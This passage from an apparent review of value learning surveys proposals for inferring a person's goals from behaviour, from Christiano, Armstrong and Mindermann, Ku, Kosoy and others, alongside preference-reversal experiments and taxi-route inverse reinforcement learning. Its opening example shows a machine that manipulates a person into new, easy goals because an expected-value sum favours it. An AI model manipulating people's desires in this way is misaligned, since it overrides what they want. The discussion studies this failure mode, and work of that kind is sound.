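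Keeping manipulation out of the chosen lives requires a further assumption, as Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix. Suppose a machine can either leave a person alone or change how they act, with anything from a misleading advertisement to brain surgery. The table includes what the person does after the interference, but two accounts fit every row. Either the person still has their old goals and the machine has forced them to act against those goals, or the person is perfectly rational and now has new goals.

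A machine that gives the second account even a small probability may have a reason to interfere. Say the person's life is worth 10 points by their own goals if the machine leaves them alone. The machine could instead make them pursue something so easy to get that it would be worth 1,000 points, if it counted as their goal, while their old goals would get only 5 points. If the machine thinks there is a 1% chance that the new goal counts, interfering has an expected value of

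$$0.01 \times 1000 + 0.99 \times 5 = 14.95$$

points, so it interferes.

Another option is to trust people's easy decisions more than their hard ones. One reader of Christiano's essay described a person who declines to shoot themselves in the foot. The same person must then say whether some distant digit of pi is even, with a shot in the foot as the penalty for a wrong answer, and gets it wrong. A machine that assumed perfect rationality would infer that they wanted to be shot. A machine that treated people as optimisers with limited computing power would attribute the wrong answer to the difficulty of the calculation and infer what the person wanted from the easy choice. The reader sketched a formula for this, with a prior over goals and over kinds of limited optimiser, but admitted that people probably make different mistakes from the optimisers it describes.

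Christiano replied that most of the "magic" was in the prior, and that removing it was the open problem, which he was pessimistic about solving. He preferred to use the person's policy to guide a process of deliberation, without looking for goals behind the policy.

### Defining values by the outcome of deliberation

Christiano had described one such process several years earlier, in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for giving an AI system a way to find out what is valuable instead of a list of valuable things, and the paper tries to make this idea precise. According to the blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, the proposal is to make a mathematical model of a single human brain, then specify an environment in which that brain will spend centuries reflecting on what is good. The utility function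 is whatever the brain comes up with.

Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a definition of the same kind for the value of a possible world $w$:

$$U(w) = \text{how good I would judge } w \text{ to be, after an idealised process of reflection.}$$

Nobody could calculate this, but it can still be defined exactly. The blog post compares it to defining $n$ as the number of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$.

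With Christiano's table, the machine wouldn't need the brain model. The table already has rows for a person who spends a very long time reflecting in the chosen environment, so the machine could look up what they conclude. Anyone who accepts that this conclusion represents what the person wants has an answer to the easy goal inference problem. That is a large assumption, and it also covers the choice of environment, which the designer fixes in advance. In Dai's version, the person helps choose the conditions for reflection.

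Christiano didn't consider the proposal an adequate solution. He claimed only that, to his knowledge, it was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

Some objections are about whether an AI could use such a definition, and these disappear if computation is unlimited. Supporters answered that the AI wouldn't have to run the centuries of reflection, only estimate the result, much as people can guess what they will think tomorrow. Others worried that the AI might consume enormous resources to improve its estimate. Christiano later said it wasn't clear that an AI able to acquire power could reason about such an abstract definition.

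*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that the proposal leaves all the hard work to simulated people. It argues that researchers should find out how people make choices, idealise that procedure by its own standards, and give the result to an AI. To build an AI friendly to the tiny worm *C. elegans*, for example, they would start by studying how the worm makes decisions. A defender of Christiano's approach replied that nobody had a workable plan for doing this directly with humans, and asked to be told if one turned up.

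A more serious worry is that the deliberation itself could go wrong. One critic pointed out that social pressure or a strange environment might distort people's values in ways we can't yet predict. Since we can recognise these as failures from outside, the critic argued, the outcome of deliberation can't be what we mean by human values. Supporters can answer that the people deliberating could notice the same dangers and guard against them. But they would have to do so before the dangers had affected their judgement, and the definition has no independent standard for checking whether they did.

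*An argument against indirect normativity* mentioned a further objection, related to blackmail by agents that the victim can only reason about. Its author withheld the details but said Christiano agreed that the objection was serious. A commenter replied that blackmail threatens many AI designs, whether or not their goals are defined indirectly.

### Whether behaviour contains everything a person wants

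All the proposals so far could, in principle, use the table alone. Some people doubt that any method limited to behaviour can succeed. One reader of Christiano's essay imagined an agent with two desires, X and Y, inside a larger system that lets only X affect what it does, so the system's policy contains no trace of Y. The reader suggested that people might be similar, because they have filters that stop them from acting on some desires or even talking about them. Someone could learn about these desires from the structure of the brain but not from the policy.

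Another reader asked why we should treat Y as a real goal and not a pretence, and how we could tell which it was by inspecting a brain. The first reader also raised the broader possibility that two creatures could behave identically but have different inner experiences, and that some of those differences might matter to their values.

The complete table weakens the example of the filters because it includes situations in which the person believes nobody will ever find out what they did, and many hidden desires would show up there. The table can't reveal a desire that would never affect what a person did in any situation. But it is hard to say whether a machine should serve such a desire, and the answer depends on whether wanting something requires a disposition to act.

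### Two ways to play the same hand

Even when everyone agrees that a desire affects behaviour, looking inside the person can add useful evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from Texas Hold'em, a form of poker in which players combine their own two cards with five shared ones. The shared cards are the seven of hearts, the ten of clubs, the ten of spades, the queen of clubs and the king of diamonds. Alice holds the king of clubs and the king of hearts, which gives her three kings and two tens. Of the 990 pairs Bob could hold, only the two remaining tens would beat her, but he has been playing very confidently.

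Alice can call, in which case the better hand wins the money, or she can fold. Perhaps she wants the money. Or perhaps she wants Bob, and hopes that a big win will put him in a good mood. What she does depends on both her motive and her expectations:

| | Expects to win the hand | Expects to lose the hand |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the money | Calls | Folds |
| Wants Bob | Folds | Calls |

Alice calls. As *Poker example* explains, this rules out some combinations of belief and preference but doesn't settle either one separately.

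Suppose we can see the program that Alice's brain is running. One program might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above one half. The cards give her a 989 in 990 chance, so she calls. Another might estimate her chance from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below one half. If Bob's confidence lowers the estimate to 30%, she also calls. Alice seems to be playing for money if her brain runs the first program, and for love if it runs the second.

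This conclusion depends on the names the programmer gave the variables. The love program calculates a number from Bob's behaviour and calls if that number is below one half. If we rename the number "Bob's chance of winning", the same program describes someone who wants Bob's money and calls because she thinks he is bluffing. A computer would run the program identically under either name. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols get their meanings. It is harder to answer for a brain, because a brain has no variable names.

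We could try to work out what the number means by seeing what changes it. If it falls when Bob looks confident, it could be an estimate of Alice's chance of winning, or a very bad estimate of Bob's. To rule out the second, we have to assume that Alice's estimates are fairly sensible, which is again an assumption about her planner.

Correct labels would still leave room for doubt. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* describes a program that combines the two kinds of evidence:

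$$P_{\text{win}} = a\,h_1 + (1-a)\,h_2.$$

Here $h_1$ is the estimate from the cards, $h_2$ is the estimate from Bob's behaviour, and $a$ is the weight given to the cards. Alice calls if $P_{\text{win}}$ is above one half. With $h_1 = 0.999$ and $h_2 = 0.3$, she calls if $a$ is 0.5 and folds if $a$ is 0.2. We can't tell from the program whether a weight of 0.2 is a bias or good judgement about Bob.

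*Figuring out what Alice wants* considers the objection that we could watch Alice for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that in practice we could tell what a human Alice wanted, for example by watching her play when she already knew Bob's cards. They add that we already make a great many normative assumptions when we analyse other people's behaviour in this way. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, Armstrong called the wider research idea behind these programs very preliminary and hoped that something better would soon replace it.

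### Finding a decision algorithm in the brain

June Ku, who has a background in both philosophy and programming, proposed a systematic way to interpret a brain in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*. Like Christiano, she assumes unlimited computation, but she replaces the table with a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it. The machine considers many possible decision algorithms, each of which describes a brain in terms of beliefs and preferences. It chooses one by three criteria:

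- the steps of the algorithm correspond to the causal processes in the brain;
- the algorithm gives a compact description of the person's behaviour;
- the interpretation is charitable, meaning that it makes the person coherent and good at pursuing their goals.

The first criterion uses evidence that is not in the table. That evidence could show whether a brain estimates Alice's chances from the cards or watches Bob. If something in the brain worked like a preference, that would count against the indifferent planner. Charity, the main normative assumption, plays much the same role as Lewis's rationalisation principle.

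Ku also needs to say what the brain's symbols refer to. In her theory, sense data refer to their own occurrence, and other symbols get their meanings from logical and causal combinations of these. This is meant to supply the labels missing from the poker example.

The machine then goes beyond the person's present preferences. People have standards for how to decide and what to value, but don't always meet them. So the machine considers many ways the person could develop, and combines the values they would end up with. It gives more weight to versions of the person that better satisfy their own standards, provided that their values haven't changed too much for unrelated reasons. The output is a utility function for each person. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* then combines these functions by finding something like their centre of gravity, a step Christiano's problem doesn't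 require.

Ku wrote the theory as a computer program for an infinitely powerful machine. One reader suspected that it contained steps nobody knows how to carry out, such as finding the values of a person's "rational self". She replied that, as far as she knew, only Kolmogorov complexity was uncomputable, and that a finite approximation could replace it. She said the other steps would take an extremely long time but could be computed. About 42% of the procedures had automated tests, mostly the easier ones.

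Other criticisms concerned what the program calculates. A reader of *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* pointed out that a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine whether a middling outcome is better than an even chance of the best or the worst. Ku accepted this and planned to rank gambles as well. The same reader noticed that the compromise between people depends on how the machine divides the world into outcomes, and Ku replied that her first version takes that division as given. Someone else asked how the machine could identify which changes in a person's values were unrelated distortions. This matters because learning something and being worn down by pressure may both change a person's values.

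In a discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, Ku said that a practical AI would use approximations and might never have direct data about a brain. She wanted to give it an accurate concept of what it was approximating. A machine that did have her causal model could predict people's actions in detail. Gorman and Armstrong warn that such knowledge makes an AI more powerful whether or not it shares human values.

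### Scoring goals by how hard they are to achieve

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, has proposed a way to compare goals that a machine could apply to a policy without interpreting the brain behind it. It uses algorithmic information, the same measure of description length that Armstrong and Mindermann used, but for a different purpose. Leaving aside how she treats beliefs and the physical world, the score of a utility function $U$ for a policy $\pi$ is

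$$\text{score}(U) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi'}\big[\,\mathbb{E}(U \mid \pi') \ge \mathbb{E}(U \mid \pi)\,\big] - K(U).$$

Here $\pi'$ is a policy drawn at random, with simpler policies more likely, and $K(U)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $U$. The score is high when few policies would serve the goal as well as the person does and the goal is short to describe.

The example of a strong chess player shows how this deals with the degenerate explanations. The figures below are invented, and "difficulty" refers to the first term in the formula.

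| Possible goal | Difficulty of doing as well | Length of goal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at chess | 5,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 4,000 |
| Make exactly the moves the player makes | 20,000 bits | 20,000 bits | About 0 |
| Nothing matters | 0 bits | A few bits | About 0 |
| Lose at chess | About 0 bits | 1,000 bits | About −1,000 |

A goal of making exactly these moves explains the player perfectly, but describing that goal takes as long as describing the policy. If the player has no preference between outcomes, every policy does equally well. If the player wanted to lose, almost anyone could do better at that. The comparison has to exclude policies that use unlimited computing time, because otherwise a short program that searched every possible game would match any player.

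The normative assumption is that people are better at getting what they want than chance and simplicity would explain. This formalises the modest assumption that separates a reward function from its negative. It also tolerates mistakes, since the hypothesis that the chess player wants to win can still score highly if the player loses some games.

The danger is that what people are good at achieving can differ from what they want. Steinhardt and Evans's smoker may be very good at making sure he always has cigarettes and poor at looking after his health, so the score could indicate that he wants to smoke. Christiano's essay raises a more general difficulty. He thought that if there is a principled answer to what the human brain is optimising, it is most likely something like reproductive success, which isn't the answer anyone is looking for.

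### Using people's own judgements about mistakes

A smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes has an opinion about which of his desires should count. People also judge each other's desires this way, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some normative assumptions, because their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines.

Armstrong's 2019 research agenda tries to use these judgements. It begins with partial preferences. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes these as simple comparisons, such as "A is better than B", together with the mental model the person was using when they made them. Some are meta-preferences, or preferences about preferences. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) gives the example of someone who has racist instincts and would rather not have them. The machine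 sorts the partial preferences by level, starts with the highest, revises its procedure after each one, and finally produces a utility function over possible histories of the world.

Suppose the office worker prefers eating a biscuit by 3 points when they smell the biscuits, but prefers not to snack by 2 points when they think about the coming year. If both preferences count equally, eating comes out ahead by 1 point. But the worker also thinks that cravings should count half as much as plans. The machine applies this weighting before comparing the preferences, which reduces the craving to 1.5 points, so not snacking comes out ahead by half a point.

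The agenda leaves most of the inference to the AI, but according to Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), people have to provide the assumptions and definitions, the method for learning preferences and the process for combining them. The normative assumption is therefore partly in the meta-preferences and partly in the rules for using them. If the worker decides the next day that they are too strict with themselves, those rules have to determine which judgement prevails. The machine also has to recognise a mental model in a brain, which brings back the problem of labelling Alice's variables. Armstrong and Mindermann's own evidence that people's accounts of their values change with the order of the questions suggests that the inputs may be unstable.

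*Recognising the importance of preference change* argues that asking what people would want if they were calm, fully informed and had plenty of time does not avoid these problems, because the choice of those conditions is itself a meta-preference. The same argument applies to the environment in which the person's simulated self deliberates in Christiano's 2012 proposal. If the person would object to that environment, it is unclear why they should accept the verdict.

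*Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives meta-preferences a smaller role. In its proposal, a machine would estimate a person's well-being from their behaviour, feedback and language, and meta-preferences would restrict what the machine may do to increase that estimate. For example, they could limit how far the machine shifts someone's beliefs or desires. This could prevent some of the damage from a wrong estimate, but it doesn't show how to get the estimate right.

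### The lack of a toy demonstration

None of these proposals appears to have passed even the simple test of recovering a known goal from an agent whose errors aren't known in advance. Dai's suggestion is an outline, and Christiano's 2012 definition depends on centuries of deliberation that nobody can simulate. The poker programs are easy to run, but their variable names reveal the answer. Ku's automated tests check parts of her code but don't show that the whole program can find anyone's values. Kosoy's score is precise enough to try on small artificial agents, though that wouldn't show whether it works for people. Armstrong's agenda describes how to build a person's utility function but doesn't build one.

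Christiano warned that the problem would remain very tough even for a human making fairly simple decisions in a toy universe.

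## Whether people have a definite goal to infer

All the proposals in the previous section assume that a person has a goal to find. Christiano wasn't sure of this, so he thought cognitive science might show that his question was ill defined.

His doubt comes from how human brains arose. He describes human decisions as the product of a complicated mess of interacting processes, which evolution optimised for reproduction. It isn't clear that there is any good answer to what someone with such a brain would do if they never made a mistake. He thinks the most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimising is reproductive success. That is a definite goal, and it may explain why people have many of their desires, but it describes those desires badly. Many people who could have another child use contraception instead, and a machine that treated this as a mistake and corrected it would be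 working against what they want.

That leaves open whether the processes in a brain together have any other goal. Psychologists have studied part of this question by testing whether people have settled preferences before anyone asks them to choose.

### Preferences that depend on the question

Suppose someone can choose between two bets. The safe bet has a 35 in 36 chance of winning \$4, and otherwise loses \$1. The long shot has an 11 in 36 chance of winning \$16, and otherwise loses \$1.50. On average, the safe bet pays \$3.86 and the long shot pays \$3.85.

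In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave people pairs of bets like these. Participants first chose their preferred bet from each pair and later put a price on each bet separately. Often they chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. In the first of three experiments, 127 of the 173 participants priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The other experiments varied whether people named buying or selling prices, and whether they played the bets for real or received an hourly wage.

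Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people think differently when pricing a bet than when choosing between two. To price a bet, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards. They usually adjust too little, which favours the long shot. When people choose between two bets, they have no such natural starting point.

The inconsistency can cost people money. Suppose someone prices the long shot at \$5 and the safe bet at \$3.80, but prefers the safe bet when choosing between them. A dealer can sell them the long shot for \$5, swap it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for \$3.80. They end up with no bet and \$1.20 less than they started with. At least one of their answers must be a poor guide to what they want, but nothing in the answers identifies which one. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought one need not call the behaviour irrational.

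Other experiments have reproduced the finding. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports the same pattern among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, including for bets that lose money on average. Loomes and Pogrebna recount that David Grether and Charles Plott brought the effect to economists' attention in 1979, after experiments designed to explain it away had reproduced it.

The anchoring experiments mentioned earlier suggest that people may partly invent the value of even an ordinary purchase on the spot. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reports six such experiments. In the best known, students wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would pay that price for each of several products, and then stated the most they would pay. According to *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*,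 students whose numbers were in the bottom fifth priced a bottle of Côtes du Rhône at \$8.64 on average, and those in the top fifth priced it at \$27.91.

Whatever number each student had, the students also tended to offer more for products that seemed better. Someone who saw only these answers might think that the students were answering from stable preferences, even though a random number had helped to determine how high their offers were overall. Ariely and colleagues found that experience with a product didn't reduce the effect, and that market forces didn't necessarily reduce it either.

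In Christiano's table, the same student would face every possible starting number, so a machine could infer that the price depended on it. But no row would be marked as the true price. The machine could learn that the student prefers the better bottle, and perhaps that the cheaper one is worth between \$9 and \$28.

*Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* gives evidence that people may not even know whether an experience is good or bad. The question students were asked first affected whether they treated hearing their professor read poetry as good or bad. Those first asked whether they would pay to attend then offered money, while those first asked whether they would attend if paid wanted compensation, and both groups named larger amounts for longer readings.

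The size of these effects is less certain than the early results suggest. Ariely writes in HuffPost's *The Fallacy of Supply and Demand* that the class in the wine experiment had 55 students, so each fifth contained only about 11. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported in 2012 that random anchors had only very weak effects on what people would pay or accept for common goods, and no effect for simple lotteries. Two years later, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated an experiment in which Ariely and colleagues had paid people to listen to unpleasant sounds, and found a much weaker effect.

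The experiments also concern matters where people have little at stake. The two bets above differ by one cent on average, and few students already have a firm view about the price of a particular wine. The results are therefore weak evidence that people have no settled view about their health or their children.

### Keeping only the choices that never change

Economists face a practical version of this problem, because they often judge a tax or a law by how well it satisfies people's preferences. If those preferences change with the wording of a question, it is unclear which should count. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed counting only the preferences that hold under all conditions.

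They describe each choice by the set of available options $X$ and the condition $d$ under which the person chooses, such as the time of day or the order in which the options appear. Let $C(X,d)$ be what the person chooses. Then $x$ ranks above $y$ if the person never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available:

$$x \mathrel{P^*} y \iff y \notin C(X,d) \ \text{ for every } (X,d) \text{ in which } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both available.}$$

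Suppose the runner on the sofa could also spend Monday evening doing unpaid overtime, and that they sometimes commit to a choice on Sunday and sometimes decide on the day.

| Options | Chosen on Sunday | Chosen on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Run or sofa | Run | Sofa |
| Run or overtime | Run | Run |
| Sofa or overtime | Sofa | Sofa |
| All three | Run | Sofa |

The run and the sofa both rank above overtime, because the person never chooses overtime when either is available. Neither ranks above the other, because the choice between them depends on the day. The result is a partial ranking, which leaves some comparisons open.

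This is a cautious way to use inconsistent choices, but it isn't enough to take a machine beyond copying the person. If the person ever chooses $y$ when $x$ is available, by definition $x$ doesn't rank above $y$. So under this ranking, nothing the person chooses counts as a mistake. A machine could still help by giving the person options they wouldn't otherwise have had, but it would have no grounds for getting the runner off the sofa.

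Data from new conditions can remove comparisons from the ranking but cannot add any. Christiano's table includes rows in which the person is exhausted, has just heard a brilliant speech in praise of overtime, or has false memories of a happy life spent doing it. If they choose overtime in even one of those rows, the ranking no longer includes a comparison between overtime and the sofa. A ranking based on every possible condition might contain few comparisons.

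Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an economist to exclude some choices, for example when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. If the runner stayed in on Monday because they wrongly believed it was raining, the economist can exclude that choice. But if they knew the facts and felt tired, excluding it requires a further assumption about which of their choices reflects what they want.

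### The rational agent inside the person

Many behavioural economists try to work out what someone would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They argue that it treats a human being as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences. The economist's task is then to remove the distortion. They see no good psychological reason to believe that such an agent exists.

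A diner might want cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is, despite knowing how each tastes and how each affects their health. Someone who reasoned perfectly could still find the nearer food more tempting, so correcting the diner's reasoning might not settle which they want. It would do so only if the diner already had a preference between cake and fruit that the display was hiding, and whether people have such underlying preferences is disputed.

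This objection applies directly to IRL, where the reward function is the inner agent and the planner is the shell. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that any behaviour can be described this way, using any reward function, so if such a description fits someone, that is no evidence that their mind works like that.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct people's preferences without believing in an inner agent, since they may only want a better guide to what is good for someone. Bernheim has also defended his approach, arguing that it starts from choices and doesn't need true preferences behind them. Both replies work well for errors of fact. If someone swallows the wrong pill, we only have to know which pill they thought they were taking. The replies help less with the diner, who made no such error. Bernheim and Rangel's method would leave cake and fruit unranked,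 which seems reasonable, but anyone who wants a complete reward function has to rank them using something other than the diner's choices.

### Values that depend on experience

Wei Dai's worry that different experiences would give the same person different values applies to the things people care about most, whereas a choice between cake and fruit matters little. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah said that if different life experiences make someone a different person with different values, that is a very good reason to think the search for their true utility function is doomed. Starting from the person as they are today would not be enough, because their values might still depend on which convincing moral argument they happened to hear next.

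One commenter was more hopeful, suggesting that if values change with experience in ways we can understand, a machine might learn the distribution of values that a person could end up with. Shah replied that he meant a single function that would lead to the best outcome if a machine maximised it perfectly.

Shah did think that such a function exists in some sense, even though people contradict themselves. He argued that, in theory, one could rank every possible sequence of actions, take the best, and find a utility function for which that sequence is optimal. This requires only that a ranking exists, which he found very reasonable. Another commenter objected that much of the ranking would require difficult judgement calls, and that words like "best" already assume a standard that nobody knows how to describe. Shah agreed that he was using "best" normatively. He claimed only that there is,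 in principle, some best way of making those calls, and he allowed that it might depend on our own judgement.

Once there is a ranking, it is easy to find a utility function, such as one that gives 1 point to the best sequence and 0 to every other. But all the difficulty is in the ranking, and Shah's argument doesn't show that anything about the person determines it. If someone could become either a devoted monk or a devoted parent, and would endorse whichever life they had led, the table contains both endorsements but no row that shows which life ranks higher.

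Lukas Gloor examines this possibility in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, the last part of a series defending moral anti-realism, the view that there are no moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. He calls a person's values under-defined if even all the facts about that person wouldn't single out one correct account of what they value. Values can be under-defined to different degrees. This problem differs from the one Armstrong and Mindermann describe because even a complete account of the person's brain wouldn't settle what they value.

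Gloor asks what would happen if someone could reflect in ideal conditions, perhaps in a comfortable house by a lake, with a superintelligent adviser and simulated copies of themselves who had read the same philosophers in a different order. The person would still have to make many decisions about how to proceed, and each could affect the outcome:

- Years alone might distort their judgement, but the company they chose would influence them too.
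- The adviser would have to present the arguments in some order and in some words.
- With the outside world on pause, no cause would be urgent, so the person might be less likely to devote themselves to one.
- Without rivals to impress, they might think more carefully, or adopt values too extreme to motivate them in ordinary life.

None of these has an obviously correct setting. If small changes to them led the person to confident but very different conclusions, Gloor would call the person's values under-defined. He thinks people partly discover their values and partly create them by forming convictions, and that the creation of values receives too little attention.

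Nobody can run this experiment, so nobody knows how much a real person's conclusions would vary. The commenter who questioned Shah's use of "best" hoped that his own conclusions would stay close to what he already considered most important, as long as nobody was trying to steer him. If he is right, the choice of conditions matters much less.

### Values without a common scale

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues question whether preferences are the right thing to infer. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, so a list of what someone prefers leaves out why they prefer it. Without those reasons, a machine is unlikely to extend the list to new situations in ways the person would endorse.

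Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to model a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by several separate standards, such as honesty or beauty, then, where possible, weighs the results against each other to form a preference, and finally acts on it. The second stage can fail. They give the example of someone who must either stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to one that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may neither prefer one option nor consider them equally good.

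A small improvement to one option shows the difference. For example, each option might have a score from 0 to 10 for freedom and another for security, and a person might prefer one option to another only if it scores at least as high on both and higher on one.

| Option | Freedom | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 9 | 2 |
| Stay, with slightly better pay | 9 | 3 |
| Emigrate | 2 | 9 |

Suppose a person has no preference between staying in their country and emigrating. They would prefer staying with better pay to staying without it, but they still have no preference between staying with better pay and emigrating. This means staying and emigrating were not equally good to them, because better pay would then have made staying the better option. Giving each option a single number cannot represent these preferences. Emigrating would need the same number as staying, with or without better pay,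 so better pay would be worth nothing, which contradicts the person's preference for it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people have incomplete preferences of this kind, and conclude that utility functions are at best approximations. Scores on several scales, or ranges of values instead of single numbers, can represent incomplete preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single scale is often good enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people readily trade quality against cost.

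To account for mistakes, they suggest assuming that people use limited time and mental effort rationally. This would give more weight to decisions a person has thought about for longer, and they say it may avoid the ambiguity that defeats a preference for simplicity. The assumption fits errors that come from stopping a calculation early. But if people's prices for a wine came from an unfinished calculation, one would expect people to get closer to the right figure as they learned more about the product, and Ariely and colleagues found no such improvement.

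Some changes in values don't come from learning or thinking. People's values may drift, or change when they commit to a new way of life or adapt to addiction or oppression. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the later preferences in such cases are no better informed than the earlier ones. A machine that served only a person's current preferences might have reason to change them. One that combined the person's past, present and future preferences would need a weight for each.

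They conclude that a general-purpose AI system should follow the standards of a good assistant, which people would have to agree on, instead of trying to satisfy one person's preferences. They offer this as a research agenda, not a decisive argument. Some of the original problem remains, because a good assistant still has to understand what the person is trying to do and notice when they are about to make a mistake.

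### Which answers would be good enough

The evidence doesn't show that people want nothing at all, which would leave Christiano's request with nothing to approximate. The students whose prices depended on a random number still offered more for better products, and hardly anyone would choose injury over a sandwich, however the question was worded.

A person might instead have many acceptable goals, as Gloor's account suggests. Christiano asks for "any reasonable approximation", so any of these goals would be good enough if they could all be satisfied by similar outcomes. Suppose someone's reflection could end with either of two utility functions. If the best world under each achieved 95% of the possible value under the other, a machine could safely choose either function. If it achieved only 5%, the machine would in effect be deciding who the person should become. It would be hard to call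 the result an approximation of what they already wanted.

The person might also have a partial goal, with gaps where their values don't settle the matter. Christiano accepts "any reasonable representation", and a partial ranking could be one, but whether it was good enough would depend on how much it left open. A ranking that put health above illness but didn't cover how to live would barely satisfy the request. One reader of Christiano's essay suggested that where a preference is undefined or very uncertain, a machine could protect the person's ability to choose for themselves, even if they ended up with somewhat less of what they wanted. The designer would have to supply this rule for acting without an answer about what the person wants.

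So Christiano's problem could have a solution even if no one has a complete and consistent utility function. But gaps in people's preferences make the solution harder to find, because they add another explanation for inconsistent behaviour. When someone plans on Sunday to go for a run on Monday, then stays on the sofa, they may have made a mistake on Monday, or they may have no settled preference between running and staying on the sofa. Bernheim and Rangel's ranking treats this as a gap, and a model of impatience treats it as a mistake. Both fit the same rows of the table, but only the model of impatience would justify getting the person off the sofa.

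## Narrow domains where goal inference works

Even people who are unsure how to live usually know where they want to go when they get into a taxi. Christiano thinks that existing methods can infer goals in sufficiently narrow domains if people act roughly rationally there and a simple error model is roughly right. The models he had in mind assume either random noise in the record of an expert's behaviour or noisy rationality, and he writes that "so far this has been good enough."

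His example is driving from one place to another, but he doesn't say how to tell whether the inference worked. Success could mean prediction, where the machine correctly forecasts what people do in circumstances like those it learned from. It could mean transfer, where its forecasts or advice remain correct after circumstances change. It could also mean separation, where the machine can identify which actions failed to serve a person's goal, and so can do better than the person did.

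### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues studied GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They divided the records into about 13,000 trips, discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, and kept 7,403 of the rest for testing.

They assumed that every driver tried to reach a destination at the lowest cost, and that all drivers had the same costs. The cost of a road depended on its type, speed and number of lanes, and turns had their own costs. They modelled errors as noisy rationality over whole routes, so routes with equal costs were equally likely.

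Earlier methods had applied the noise to each turn instead. Suppose three routes to the airport are equally good, and two of them begin with the same left turn. If the noise applies to each turn, half the drivers go right at the start, and the other half divide between the two routes on the left. If it applies to whole routes, a third of the drivers take each one. Ziebart and colleagues compared both versions with a model in which everyone takes the fastest route:

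| Model | Average share of the route predicted correctly | Trips predicted at least 90% correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Learned costs, noise at each turn | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Learned costs, noise over whole routes | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Learning the costs improved the predictions considerably, and changing the error model improved them a little more. But success was measured only against the routes the drivers took. In a companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) explain that they tested predictions because the quality of a recommendation is difficult to assess.

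They had good reason to find it difficult. In an earlier study they cite, only 35% of 2,517 routes were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. They also asked 21 students to choose among seven routes between two familiar places, and no route got more than eight votes. Four commercial mapping services recommended three different routes for the same journey. If a driver takes a slower road, a researcher can't easily tell whether the driver misjudged the traffic or likes the road.

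If drivers care only about the listed features, the method also guarantees that the model does as well as they do, even if it finds the wrong costs. It adjusts the costs until the model's trips contain, on average, as much of each kind of road and turn as the drivers' trips do. If a driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month, the model's trips for the same journeys must average the same totals. Suppose the driver's true cost is 1 point per mile and 2 points per bridge. The driver and the model then both lose $136.3 + 24 = 160.3$ points, and their losses would be equal under any other costs too. The model does no better than the driver because the totals it has to match include the driver's wasted miles.

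A machine that always recommended the lowest-cost route, instead of reproducing the drivers' mixture of routes, might do better than the drivers if the costs were right, which the test doesn't show. The researchers reduced the risk of error by learning from taxi drivers, who they assumed knew the alternative routes well. Half the drivers had at least nine years' experience, although one had only a month.

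There is some evidence of transfer. The companion paper compares the learned costs with a model that remembers which way drivers heading for a given part of the city turned at each junction. That model predicted about 30% of trips at least 90% correctly, compared with 61% for a version of the cost model that also used the time of day and traffic reports. The memory-based model has few examples to draw on at junctions that rarely appear in the records, but the cost model can still apply the costs it has learned for features such as narrow roads and left turns.

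### Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a much larger application. The researchers trained a model on 110 million trips, and nearly all of its 360 million parameters are rewards for individual road segments. They report a 16–24% improvement in route quality at a global scale.

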